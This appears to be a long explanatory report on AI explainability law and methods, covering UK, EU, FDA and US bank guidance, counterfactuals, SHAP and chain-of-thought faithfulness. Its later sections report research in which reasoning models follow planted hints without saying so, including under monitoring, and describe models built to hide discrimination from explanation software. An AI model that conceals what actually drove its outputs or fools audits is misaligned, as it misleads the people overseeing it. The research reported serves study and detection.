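The guidance from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute separates process-based explanations, which cover governance and not computation, from outcome-based ones, which cover a particular result. The ICO applies this split to six types of explanation. Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a loan, and a loan officer has to decide whether to follow it:

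| Type | What the loan officer could learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the system recommended a refusal |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and who can review the decision |
| Data | Which of the applicant's records the system used, and how |
| Fairness | What the bank did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this applicant equitably |
| Safety and performance | What the bank did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure |
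| Impact | How the bank considered and monitors the system's effects on the applicant and on society |

The data explanation, for example, has a process-based part on where the training data came from and how the bank checked their quality, and an outcome-based part on the data used in this applicant's case. The responsibility explanation is nearly all about governance, although the ICO wants it to include how to ask for a human review.

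For the outcome-based part of the rationale explanation, the ICO wants organisations to work out how a model's variables and rules turned inputs into outputs, identify the ones that significantly influenced the result, and explain them in everyday language. The loan officer would receive only this plain-language reason for one result, but someone at the bank would have to understand the model well enough to write it. That understanding takes minutes to gain for a points table but may be impossible for a large neural network. The ICO therefore asks organisations to consider whether their model is interpretable enough, given its effect on people, and whether any extra explanation software gives accurate information.

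It also calls for them to train staff to avoid relying too much on a system's output (*automation bias*) or too little (*automation-distrust bias*). A loan officer makes the first error by approving every recommendation without reading it, and the second by ignoring a good system.

The ICO's *Part 2* states that this non-binding guidance is not intended to cover data protection compliance comprehensively, so an organisation could follow all of it and still break the law. The guidance may also change, because the ICO announced a review of it after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. According to a later notice, the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

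### Interpreting and overruling a high-risk system

The EU's equivalent duties are binding but require less explanation. Article 13 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

Interpreting an output is different from knowing the reason for it. Suppose hiring software gives an applicant 41 out of 100. A recruiter can interpret that score without knowing why the applicant received it, if she knows that it estimates the applicant's chance of staying for a year, that most successful applicants score above 60, and that the software is less accurate for people returning from a career break.

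Most of what she needs would be in the instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system has no such ability could probably omit that entry, but would still have to make the output interpretable. Article 13 therefore requires outputs that people can understand and governance information such as test results, but it doesn't guarantee a reason for each result.

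Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools and methods are available
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
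- stop the system safely.

An overseer can therefore reject an output without being entitled to a reason for it. The recruiter may overrule the score of 41, but she has to find her own grounds, perhaps by reading the applicant's CV. This works if she can judge the applicant herself, but less well if the score reflects a pattern across thousands of former employees, because she cannot check that pattern.

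People can sometimes check an AI system's output without an explanation of how the system produced it. Under Article 14, when a remote biometric identification system matches a face to a name, the deployer cannot act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They can compare the photographs themselves without knowing how the software compared them. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

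Like the other postponed high-risk rules, these duties apply to Annex III systems from December 2027. The annotated texts of *Article 13* and *Article 14* give a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Technical standards will partly determine how much transparency is enough. The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations in the meantime. It mentions a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still a draft in December 2025.

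### Whether a doctor can review the basis

US law gives software companies a reason to explain their products' recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. It must also use medical information such as test results and clinical guidelines, and must not analyse medical images or signals. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

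The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation, which is not binding. To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that companies provide:

- the software's purpose and its intended users and patients
- the medical information it needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
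- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data.

The agency's examples show how demanding this is:

| Software | What the doctor can see | What the doctor can't see | Does it meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies | The patient data used, the full studies, the strength of each, and those that best match the patient | Nothing important | Yes |
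| Ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies | The patient data used | The full studies, and those that best match the patient | No |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram | The purpose, the intended patients and a summary of performance | Which parts of the record the software used, details of the data, and the variables that influenced the result | No |

The developers of the mammogram software trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA objects that the doctor doesn't know how those cases were distributed by site, ethnicity or breast density, so she can't tell whether the results apply to her patients. She also can't learn which variables influenced the recommendation. A US credit notice would give a refused borrower that information, but not the evidence behind the model.

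The FDA wants the reason for an individual result and governance information about the system's development and testing, but it doesn't ask for the computation. A summary of the general approach is enough if it suits the reader, and the agency warns against overloading doctors with information.

An explanation is useful only if the doctor has time to read it. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the condition that doctors be able to review the basis for its recommendations, partly because automation bias increases under time pressure. The agency does not intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight and blood pressure, provided it meets that condition. If the same software predicted the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical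 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

If a doctor cannot check each recommendation the software makes, the company can still sell it, but the FDA treats the software as a device and may have to assess its safety and effectiveness first.

### Examining a bank model's theory or its results

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has the reference SR 26-2 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes two ways to check whether a model works, alongside continued monitoring:

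- *Conceptual soundness* is about whether the model should work. Reviewers examine its design, its assumptions and the choice of data.
- *Outcomes analysis* is about whether it does work. Reviewers compare its outputs with what happened.

Suppose a model predicts that 40 of 1,000 new borrowers will default, but 70 do. Outcomes analysis would show the bank that something is wrong, but not what. Reviewers checking the model's conceptual soundness might have caught the problem before the bank made the loans, for instance by noticing that all the training data came from years of low interest rates. Outcomes analysis also can't cover the applicants the bank refused, because the bank never learns whether they would have repaid.

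A neural network is hard to review for conceptual soundness because its developers may have no theory of why its particular calculations work. SR 26-2 allows for this by suggesting that, for some models, *interpretability measures*, which give evidence of how a model works, or benchmarking against other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory. A bank could choose benchmarking and never examine why its model produces a given result. The guidance is therefore mainly about governance, and evidence about reasons or computation is optional.

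The guidance is also optional. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, or agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. A bank that uses a language model to tidy its loan agreements therefore has to work out its own controls. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC, one of the other two regulators, said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of these systems.

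The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's handbook on model risk. According to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), examiners using that handbook had to consider explainability. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to decide whether it was explainable enough for its intended use.

### Using a model that the bank cannot fully explain

*Managing explanations* is a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, a body at the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. It uses *explainability* for why a model produced an output and *interpretability* for how the model's inner workings produced it. The distinction is useful, but the paper acknowledges that NIST, the US standards agency, uses the two words the other way round.

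Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed model-risk guidelines from five countries and found that few mentioned explainability. Many of the duties in the guidelines still depend on it, since a bank's directors can't properly challenge a model that nobody can explain to them. The guidelines also call for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and complexity makes a model riskier, so explanations matter most for the models that are hardest to explain.

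Buying a model from another company makes it harder to check. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because other firms had supplied it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. If applied strictly, this standard would probably rule out every commercial language model.

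Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could allow a complex model that falls somewhat short of their explainability standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In return, the bank would have to test the model often for stability, monitor its outputs and strengthen human oversight. For the riskiest uses, the bank would also have to be ready to switch the model off quickly. If the model helped to calculate how much capital the bank must hold against losses, supervisors could restrict it to certain types of risk or set a minimum for its figures.

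The compromise seems reasonable for decisions that a bank makes thousands of times. But the bank needs cases with known outcomes to show that a model performs better, so the argument for an exemption is weakest in unusual conditions, when the bank would most want to understand its model.

### Whether good test results are enough

Some writers on medical AI argue that a well-tested system may not need an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also mislead. For decades, surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong, but by then many women had undergone more drastic surgery than they needed.

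Insisting on explanations can also do harm. Suppose 100 people in a screening programme have cancer, and an opaque system would find 95 of them while an interpretable one would find 90. Choosing the interpretable system would then mean missing five more cancers. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that critics have described the preference for interpretability as a possible "lethal prejudice".

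That paper defends interpretability, partly because clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. If doctors distrust the black box and ignore its warnings, the five extra cancers will go untreated anyway. Measuring the accuracy of the doctor and the software together is therefore more useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve that combined accuracy.

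Test results also support only the tested use. The pneumonia model was right about asthma patients who received intensive care, but using it to decide who could go without that care would have been dangerous. Supporters of testing can reasonably reply that developers should test each use separately and that hospitals should keep to the tested uses.

### Whether people explain themselves any better

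Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue instead that critics of opaque software overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may take to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, then sincerely cite her income as the reason for the loan. Nobody asks for a record of the officer's brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues therefore object to a House of Lords committee's view that it may be necessary to delay some uses of neural networks until they can give thorough explanations.

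They support a legal right to an explanation and don't argue that testing makes one unnecessary. But they want explanations to resemble the reasons people give each other, which mention the few considerations that mattered and leave out the underlying mechanism. Mary can explain why she is staying at home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. The equivalent for the contract might be "you asked for shorter words, and 'paid' is shorter than 'payable'".

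That is a sensible standard for how much detail to give, but a reason can meet it without being faithful. If people often invent reasons afterwards, software that produces similar explanations may do so too. The law doesn't simply trust human reasons either. *Chenery* holds US agencies to the grounds they gave when they acted, and in the census case the court relied on emails and internal documents.

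In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is less dangerous because it is stable and similar from person to person. A loan officer's prejudices are familiar, so a bank knows to look for them. AI systems differ in their data and goals and change quickly, so they may make mistakes that nobody has thought to look for. While correcting a student's grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the argument about self-driving cars, which few human proofreaders would do.

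*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) uses an air crash to show that everyday reasons may not be enough. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had misreported the plane's angle, and an automatic system had pushed the nose down in response. It would be fair to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high, but that description would leave out the design flaw, the system's reliance on a single sensor. Engineers had to know about the flaw to prevent another crash.

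Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that people can usually inspect and change software more easily than a brain, and so bear more responsibility for how the software behaves. This is convincing for a flight-control system that engineers designed rule by rule, but less so for a large language model, whose developers did not choose its individual parameters and may not be able to find the cause of a bad edit. The argument still shows why an investigator might need evidence about the computation even when a professional user does not.

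### Tests cover known cases, but an edit may be new

Suppose a law firm tries an editing tool on 300 contracts and finds no harmful edits. If the true share of contracts that the tool damages is p, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1%, that chance is about 5%. The firm can therefore be fairly confident that the tool damages no more than about 1% of contracts, but it can't rule out a rate just below that. If the tool edits 2,000 contracts a year, up to 20 could contain a harmful edit, and the test doesn't show which ones. Finding no harmful edits in a test of 3,000 contracts would reduce that maximum to about two a year.

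Even this assumes that future contracts will resemble the tested ones. The tool might handle 300 contracts perfectly because none has a liability cap that depends on the definition of "Fees". It could then change "payable" to "paid" in the first contract that does. The tool that underrated manufacturing problems at a packaging site failed for a similar reason, because it had learned from a factory that made sterile products.

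Medical researchers can partly overcome this problem because many patients have the same condition and doctors can record what happens to them. Contract edits are harder to test because the effect of a bad edit may stay hidden unless the parties end up in a dispute. The firm would therefore have to pay lawyers to search the test contracts for harmful changes. The lawyers might miss some, and the firm could then wrongly conclude that the edits were safe.

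An explanation can help a professional recognise an unfamiliar case. If the mammogram software came with details of its test data, a doctor might see that the data included few women with dense breasts. She would then know to rely on the software less for a patient with dense breasts. Knowing which variables influenced the recommendation could also alert her if the software did not account for something unusual about the patient.

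The lawyer may not need an explanation from the model. Whatever reason the tool gives, he or she can search the contract for "Fees", find clause 9, and work out what the edit does to the cap. The doctor can't tell whether a recommended treatment will work just by looking at it, so she needs to see the evidence behind the recommendation and why the software applied it to her patient.

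## Counterfactuals and feature scores as substitutes for reasons

A company that can't interpret its own model can still change the inputs and observe how the output changes. Two explanation techniques use this approach. Counterfactual explanations identify what change to the inputs would have altered the result, and feature attributions score how much each input contributed to it. Researchers often propose these techniques as a way to meet legal duties to explain, because they work on almost any model and don't require the company to publish it. They provide process transparency in the sense that they give a reason for one result, but they don't show how the model computed it.

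### The smallest change that flips the result

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her she would have got it if she earned £45,000. Wachter and Mittelstadt had previously denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, but the paper proposes that companies should provide counterfactuals anyway, for favourable automated decisions as well as unfavourable ones.

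To find a counterfactual, software searches for an altered applicant x′ who resembles the real applicant x but gets a target score y′. It minimises:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, the squared term penalizes missing the target, and d is the distance between the real and altered applicants. The software raises the weight λ until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target. Because pounds and years are not comparable, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much that input typically varies in the data (its *median absolute deviation*) and add up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs.

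Suppose a lender's score is an applicant's income in thousands of pounds plus five points for each year in her job, and the pass mark is 60. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has spent four years in her job scores 50. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and job lengths by two years, three different changes are equally small:

| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Earn £10,000 more | 40 + 20 = 60 | 10/10 = 1 |
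| Stay two more years | 30 + 30 = 60 | 2/2 = 1 |
| Earn £5,000 more and stay one more year | 35 + 25 = 60 | 5/10 + 1/2 = 1 |

Any other mixture that adds ten points also has a distance of 1, so the lender cannot use the formula to choose which one to put in its letter. If another lender used the same scoring rule but its applicants' incomes typically varied by £20,000, the raise would have a distance of ½ and would be the smallest change. The applicant would then get different advice because of who else had applied to that lender.

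Models with more inputs have more counterfactuals. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 inputs. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones and finds that nearly all existing tools produce a single type of sufficient reason. For the applicant who scored 50, a £10,000 raise would be sufficient but not necessary, because two more years in her job would also be enough. A letter that mentioned only the raise could leave her thinking that income was the only obstacle.

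### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues argue that an explanation should help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation before the next one. None of these purposes requires knowing how the model works internally. Even the small neural network in their demonstration, which predicted law students' first-year grades, had 941 parameters. Listing them would not help a student, but a counterfactual can be stated in one sentence.

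A counterfactual can also reveal discrimination. One network predicted students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one black student, the predicted grade would have been average if the student had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam. This is direct evidence that the model used race. But the final counterfactuals for white students under the same model changed only their exam scores, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't show that the model ignored it.

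The results of the same experiment depended heavily on how distance was measured. When Wachter and colleagues did not adjust for how much each input varies, the software produced a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With the adjustment, it changed both students' exam scores but did not change their grade averages.

The EU's Court of Justice has accepted that a counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation of profiling.

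### What a counterfactual takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such advice is useful only if several unstated assumptions hold:

- Each input corresponds to something a person can do without disturbing the other inputs. If the applicant moves to a job that pays £42,000, her years in the job drop to zero and her score falls from 50 to 42. If she stays and gets a £5,000 raise after a year, she passes with half the increase that the letter asked for.
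- The spread of the data shows how hard a change is. The formula treats a £10,000 raise and a two-year wait as equal, but someone who needs the loan next month can't wait.
- Nothing else in her life depends on the same inputs. Staying put to build up years of service could mean turning down a job with better health insurance.
- The model is stable, always rewards movement in the recommended direction, and gives only a yes or a no. In practice, lenders retrain their models, more of a good thing can eventually count against someone, and following the advice might earn her a loan at an interest rate she would never accept.

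The lender decides how to handle each of these problems, and Barocas and colleagues think this gives it a power that few people have noticed. It could choose the counterfactual that leads to its most profitable interest rate. By focusing on what is easy to change, it could also hide that the decision depended mainly on something the applicant can't change, such as her race. Sending her more counterfactuals would help, but enough of them would reveal the model. To tailor the advice to her, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans.

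According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who made the recommended change would get the loan even if the lender had since changed its model. That would solve the problem of retraining, but it would not help the applicant who changed jobs, because her other inputs changed too and a counterfactual holds only if they stay the same.

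Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a more general limit in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the models a lender might be using that would have given the applicant the same result, then discard any that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining models are less complex, as a group, than the starting set. Counterfactuals are not informative if the lender might be using any differentiable (roughly, smooth) function, because the remaining models can still behave in almost any way on other inputs. Counterfactuals are informative if the lender guarantees a limit on how fast the score can change as the inputs change.

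Despite this result, an applicant who makes exactly the recommended change will get the loan, as long as the model and everything else about her stay the same. But she can't infer what would happen if she earned £1,000 more than the letter asked for, or if she applied when she was a year older.

### Dividing a result among the inputs

Feature attribution avoids having to choose one change, because it gives every input a score. The most widely used method is based on the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, the best-known version for AI models, treats the inputs as players and the model's output as the winnings. The score for input j is:

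Φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that excludes j, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The formula gives the average change in output when j is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

Suppose a lender's model adds 10 risk points for a missed payment and 20 for high debt, plus another 30 for having both. An applicant with both scores 60, and one with neither scores 0. There are two possible orders:

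| Order | Points added by the missed payment | Points added by high debt |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then high debt | 10 | 50 |
| High debt, then missed payment | 40 | 20 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 25 | 35 |

The averages add up to 60, as they always must. The figures 25 and 35 are not in the model itself; the method produced them by equally splitting the 30 points that are added only when both problems are present. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) offers another way to split those points when the inputs move from their original values to counterfactual ones. It breaks the move into small steps and treats the steps as players, with the equal split as a special case.

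The scores also depend on the *baseline*, the people with whom the method compares the applicant. In this table, nobody in the comparison group has missed a payment, but different proportions have high debt:

| Share of the comparison group with high debt | Score for the missed payment | Score for high debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 35 |
| Half | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| All | 40 | 0 |

Each row adds up to the gap between the applicant's 60 points and the group's average. With the same model and the same applicant, the lender could accurately report either that debt was the main factor or that it contributed nothing. US lenders have a similar choice between two approved averages when they select the reasons for a refusal.

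Researchers also disagree about what it means for an input to be unknown to the model. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes this disagreement as having split the field into competing versions of the method. Günther and colleagues explain that one common version fills in the unknown inputs with values from the whole comparison group, which can create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Another version uses only people who share the applicant's known values, but it can give a score to an input the model never uses if that input tends to accompany one it does use. A US lender that relied on such a score could name a factor it had never considered, which Regulation B forbids.

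### Disagreement and manipulation

Explanation methods involve many choices, so different methods often give different answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between them. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusing.

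The researchers then applied six attribution methods to models for tabular data, news text and images. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two methods put in the same position. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 most important words in each passage, and rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The measure is strict, since two lists of the same 11 words would score zero if no word was in the same position. Agreement was much higher in some cases, such as 0.85 for two methods applied to images. But when the researchers showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, 86% of the answers were arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or admissions that the person didn't know.

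The methods can disagree and still be accurate, because they answer different questions. LIME, an alternative to SHAP, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour close to one applicant, while SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. A developer looking for faults can run several methods and learn from each, but a refused applicant sees only the result of the method the lender chose.

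A dishonest lender can go further and design a model to deceive the explanation software. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites 2020 work by Slack and colleagues showing that SHAP and LIME can be made to hide discrimination. Such software tests a model on artificial people it creates. A model can use race to decide about real applicants but switch to a harmless rule when an input looks artificial, so the software reports the harmless rule. The survey concludes that explanations produced after the event can never certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

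Bordt and colleagues argue that a lender can influence an explanation without using a trick. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the person explaining has an interest in the result. A bank that has refused a loan would prefer an explanation that the applicant can't contest. It can choose the method, the settings, the comparison group and, to some extent, the model, and each choice may be defensible. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient about whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, the scores from a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels.

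Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations, because she can check them only if she can run the model, and then she can test it for discrimination directly. That is good advice for a regulator, but a refused applicant can't run the model and has only the bank's letter. A rule that fixed the explanation method, settings and comparison group in advance would remove much of the bank's freedom to shape the explanation, though the bank would still choose the model.

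### What readers infer, and a proposed remedy

Much of that evidence is several years old and comes from small models, but the methods remain in use, and recent studies have found further problems in how people interpret them. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people about an AI system that assessed requests for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally understood what SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a third type of chart showed. When an explanation lacked information they wanted, they often made it up without noticing. For example, someone might see that an input lowered the score and wrongly conclude that increasing that input would help.

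Giving the participants more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes. Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people to test a chatbot that first told users why their conclusion didn't follow, then gave them a suitable explanation. The chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, an audit of 3,735 interactions between people and AI systems, found that Shapley explanations could make people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions more accurate.

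A group that included several of the researchers behind the 2025 proof has since proposed *explanation cards*, which state what a reader can and can't conclude from an explanation. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give an example based on old German credit data. The bank advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. The card adds that:

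- the advice holds as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant does not open a checking account
- housing and other loans make no difference
- a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the result
- similar applicants under 26.5 years old get the same advice.

For the applicant who earned £30,000, a card could warn that the raise has to come from her present employer.

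The group also designed a card for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. In one example, the SHAP scores for age rise with age among similar patients, yet one patient's predicted risk falls if the doctor enters a higher age. Changing the age also changes the scores of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, and a chart of the age scores doesn't show those changes. The card adds lines showing how far the prediction could move. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to treat the age scores as the effect of age.

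Cards seem a clear improvement because they make the company responsible for stating limits that readers now have to guess. The mathematics also supports them, since a counterfactual becomes informative once it comes with a region in which it holds. If that region is tiny, the card shows this clearly. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies comply with Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act, but they have not yet tested the cards on users. The company also still chooses which counterfactual goes on the card. A reader of the German card would learn that opening a checking account can make her lose the loan, but she would not learn the reason.

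### Testing the contract edit

Both techniques can be applied to the change from "payable" to "paid", although a language model makes this harder than a credit score. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, identify four difficulties and suggest how to handle them:

- The output is a text and not a yes or a no, so another program has to check it for the feature of interest. Here it would check whether the definition of "Fees" says "paid".
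- The order of words matters, so the tester has to decide whether to work with words, sentences or whole documents.
- The tester also has to decide what to put in place of the original text. The researchers mostly used underscores, which signal to the model that something is there.
- The same prompt can produce different outputs, so the tester has to compare how often each version produces the feature.

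The researchers demonstrated the method on political leaning, toxicity and sentiment, not on contracts. Suppose the lawyer's instruction was "tidy this contract and prefer short words". The software company hides one part of the prompt at a time and runs each version 100 times, with these invented results:

| Hidden text | Runs that changed "payable" to "paid" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 |
| "and prefer short words" | 8 |
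| The payment schedule, which uses "paid" | 47 |
| Clause 9 | 61 |

This would be good evidence that the preference for short words triggered most of the edits and that the wording of the payment schedule contributed to some. Hiding clause 9 made almost no difference, so the liability cap probably played no part. That matters to a customer who suspects that someone set up the tool to lower the cap. It also suggests that the model changed the definition without taking the cap into account.

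The test can miss a cause. If two passages were each enough to trigger the edit, hiding only one would not prevent it, so the company would have to hide both to detect their effect. The test also requires the original prompt and the same version of the model, and some editing tools do not keep the prompt.

A Shapley value for each word of the prompt would give more detail but be harder to interpret. The ten words of the definition alone form 1,024 possible groups, so for a whole contract the software could only test a sample. Goethals and colleagues also cite work by Mohammadi, who used Shapley values to show that apparently unimportant words can have a disproportionate influence on a language model's output. The highest score might therefore go to "the", and the lawyer would learn almost nothing from it. If it went to "short", she would know where to look in the instruction, but not what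 the change was for or whether brevity was a good enough reason to alter a defined term.

The Shapley formula can also divide up the edit's legal effect. When the customer had paid for one month, the edit cost it £800,000. That loss occurs only when the contract has both the edit's new definition and the cap in clause 9. If the baseline is a contract with neither, the formula assigns £400,000 to each. If the baseline is the draft the lawyer started from, which already had the cap, the formula assigns all £800,000 to the edit. The lawyer would want the second answer, but the formula can't produce either one until someone has read clause 9 and worked out the loss.

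## Reasons written by the model and evidence from inside it

A language model can write a fluent reason for every edit it makes, such as a margin comment that it adds to a contract after the edit. A *reasoning model* also writes intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. If they are faithful, both texts offer process transparency in the sense that they give a reason for one result. Only the chain of thought could have caused the edit, because the model writes the comment afterwards. Researchers have mostly tested chains of thought.

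### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness has three steps:

1. Give the model a task and record its answer.
2. Give it the same task with a hint that favours a different answer.
3. If the answer changes to match the hint, check whether the model mentions the hint in its reasoning.

If a model follows a hint in its prompt but gives only other reasons for its answer, its explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out something that changed the result. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this test.

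Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%, according to 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a Japanese explainer on the research. Claude's reasoning was about 1.4 times as long when it left out the hint, and it often took a roundabout route, such as checking the options one at a time, which a reader could easily mistake for thoroughness.

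Later studies use different definitions of disclosure, so disclosure rates are hard to compare across studies. *Lie to Me* (2026) instructs its judges to count a disclosure only if the model gives the hint as a reason for its answer. A mention doesn't count if the model then dismisses the hint or reasons independently of it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) looks for a stated decision to adapt the answer to the hint.

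Gema and colleagues' measures can be applied to the contract. Suppose a software company runs its editing tool 100 times on the supply contract, and "payable" becomes "paid" in 20 runs. The company then adds an email in which the supplier asks for a lower liability cap, and the edit appears in 60 runs out of 100. In 15 of those 60, the model writes that it made the edit because of the email. The three measures are:

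- cue-following rate: 60/100 = 60%
- verbalised commitment rate: 15/60 = 25%
- unverbalised adoption rate: 60% × (1 − 25%) = 45%.

The 45% figure overstates the model's failure to disclose, because about 20 of the edits would have happened without the email. The email added about 40 edits, and the model acknowledged at most 15 of them, so it left at least 25 unexplained. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the hint.

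The main finding matters for any system that reads more than the user's message. The study gave 15 open-weight models hints about a user's preferences, such as political views or level of expertise. The hints were either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails or personal notes, and they either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. Every model disclosed its decision less often when the hint came through a tool, and less often when it had to infer the preference. The gap in disclosure rates between hints in the user's message and hints from a tool was 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points.

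A contract assistant may open an email chain, a style guide and last year's agreement before editing a contract. If it behaves like the models in the study, it is least likely to acknowledge the influences that the lawyer probably doesn't know about. The study doesn't cover the leading closed models, and its disclosure rates depend on which language model is the judge. With a second judge, the rates were higher for every model, but the main pattern held.

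### Influences that nobody planted

A prompt in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns the model against writing something that doesn't represent its true reasoning and against leaving out something that was causally important. A hint test detects an omission only if the model leaves out a hint that the tester thought to plant. If a model prefers "paid" because the phrase "fees paid" was common in its training text, there is no hint to remove, so the test can't detect that the model left this reason out.

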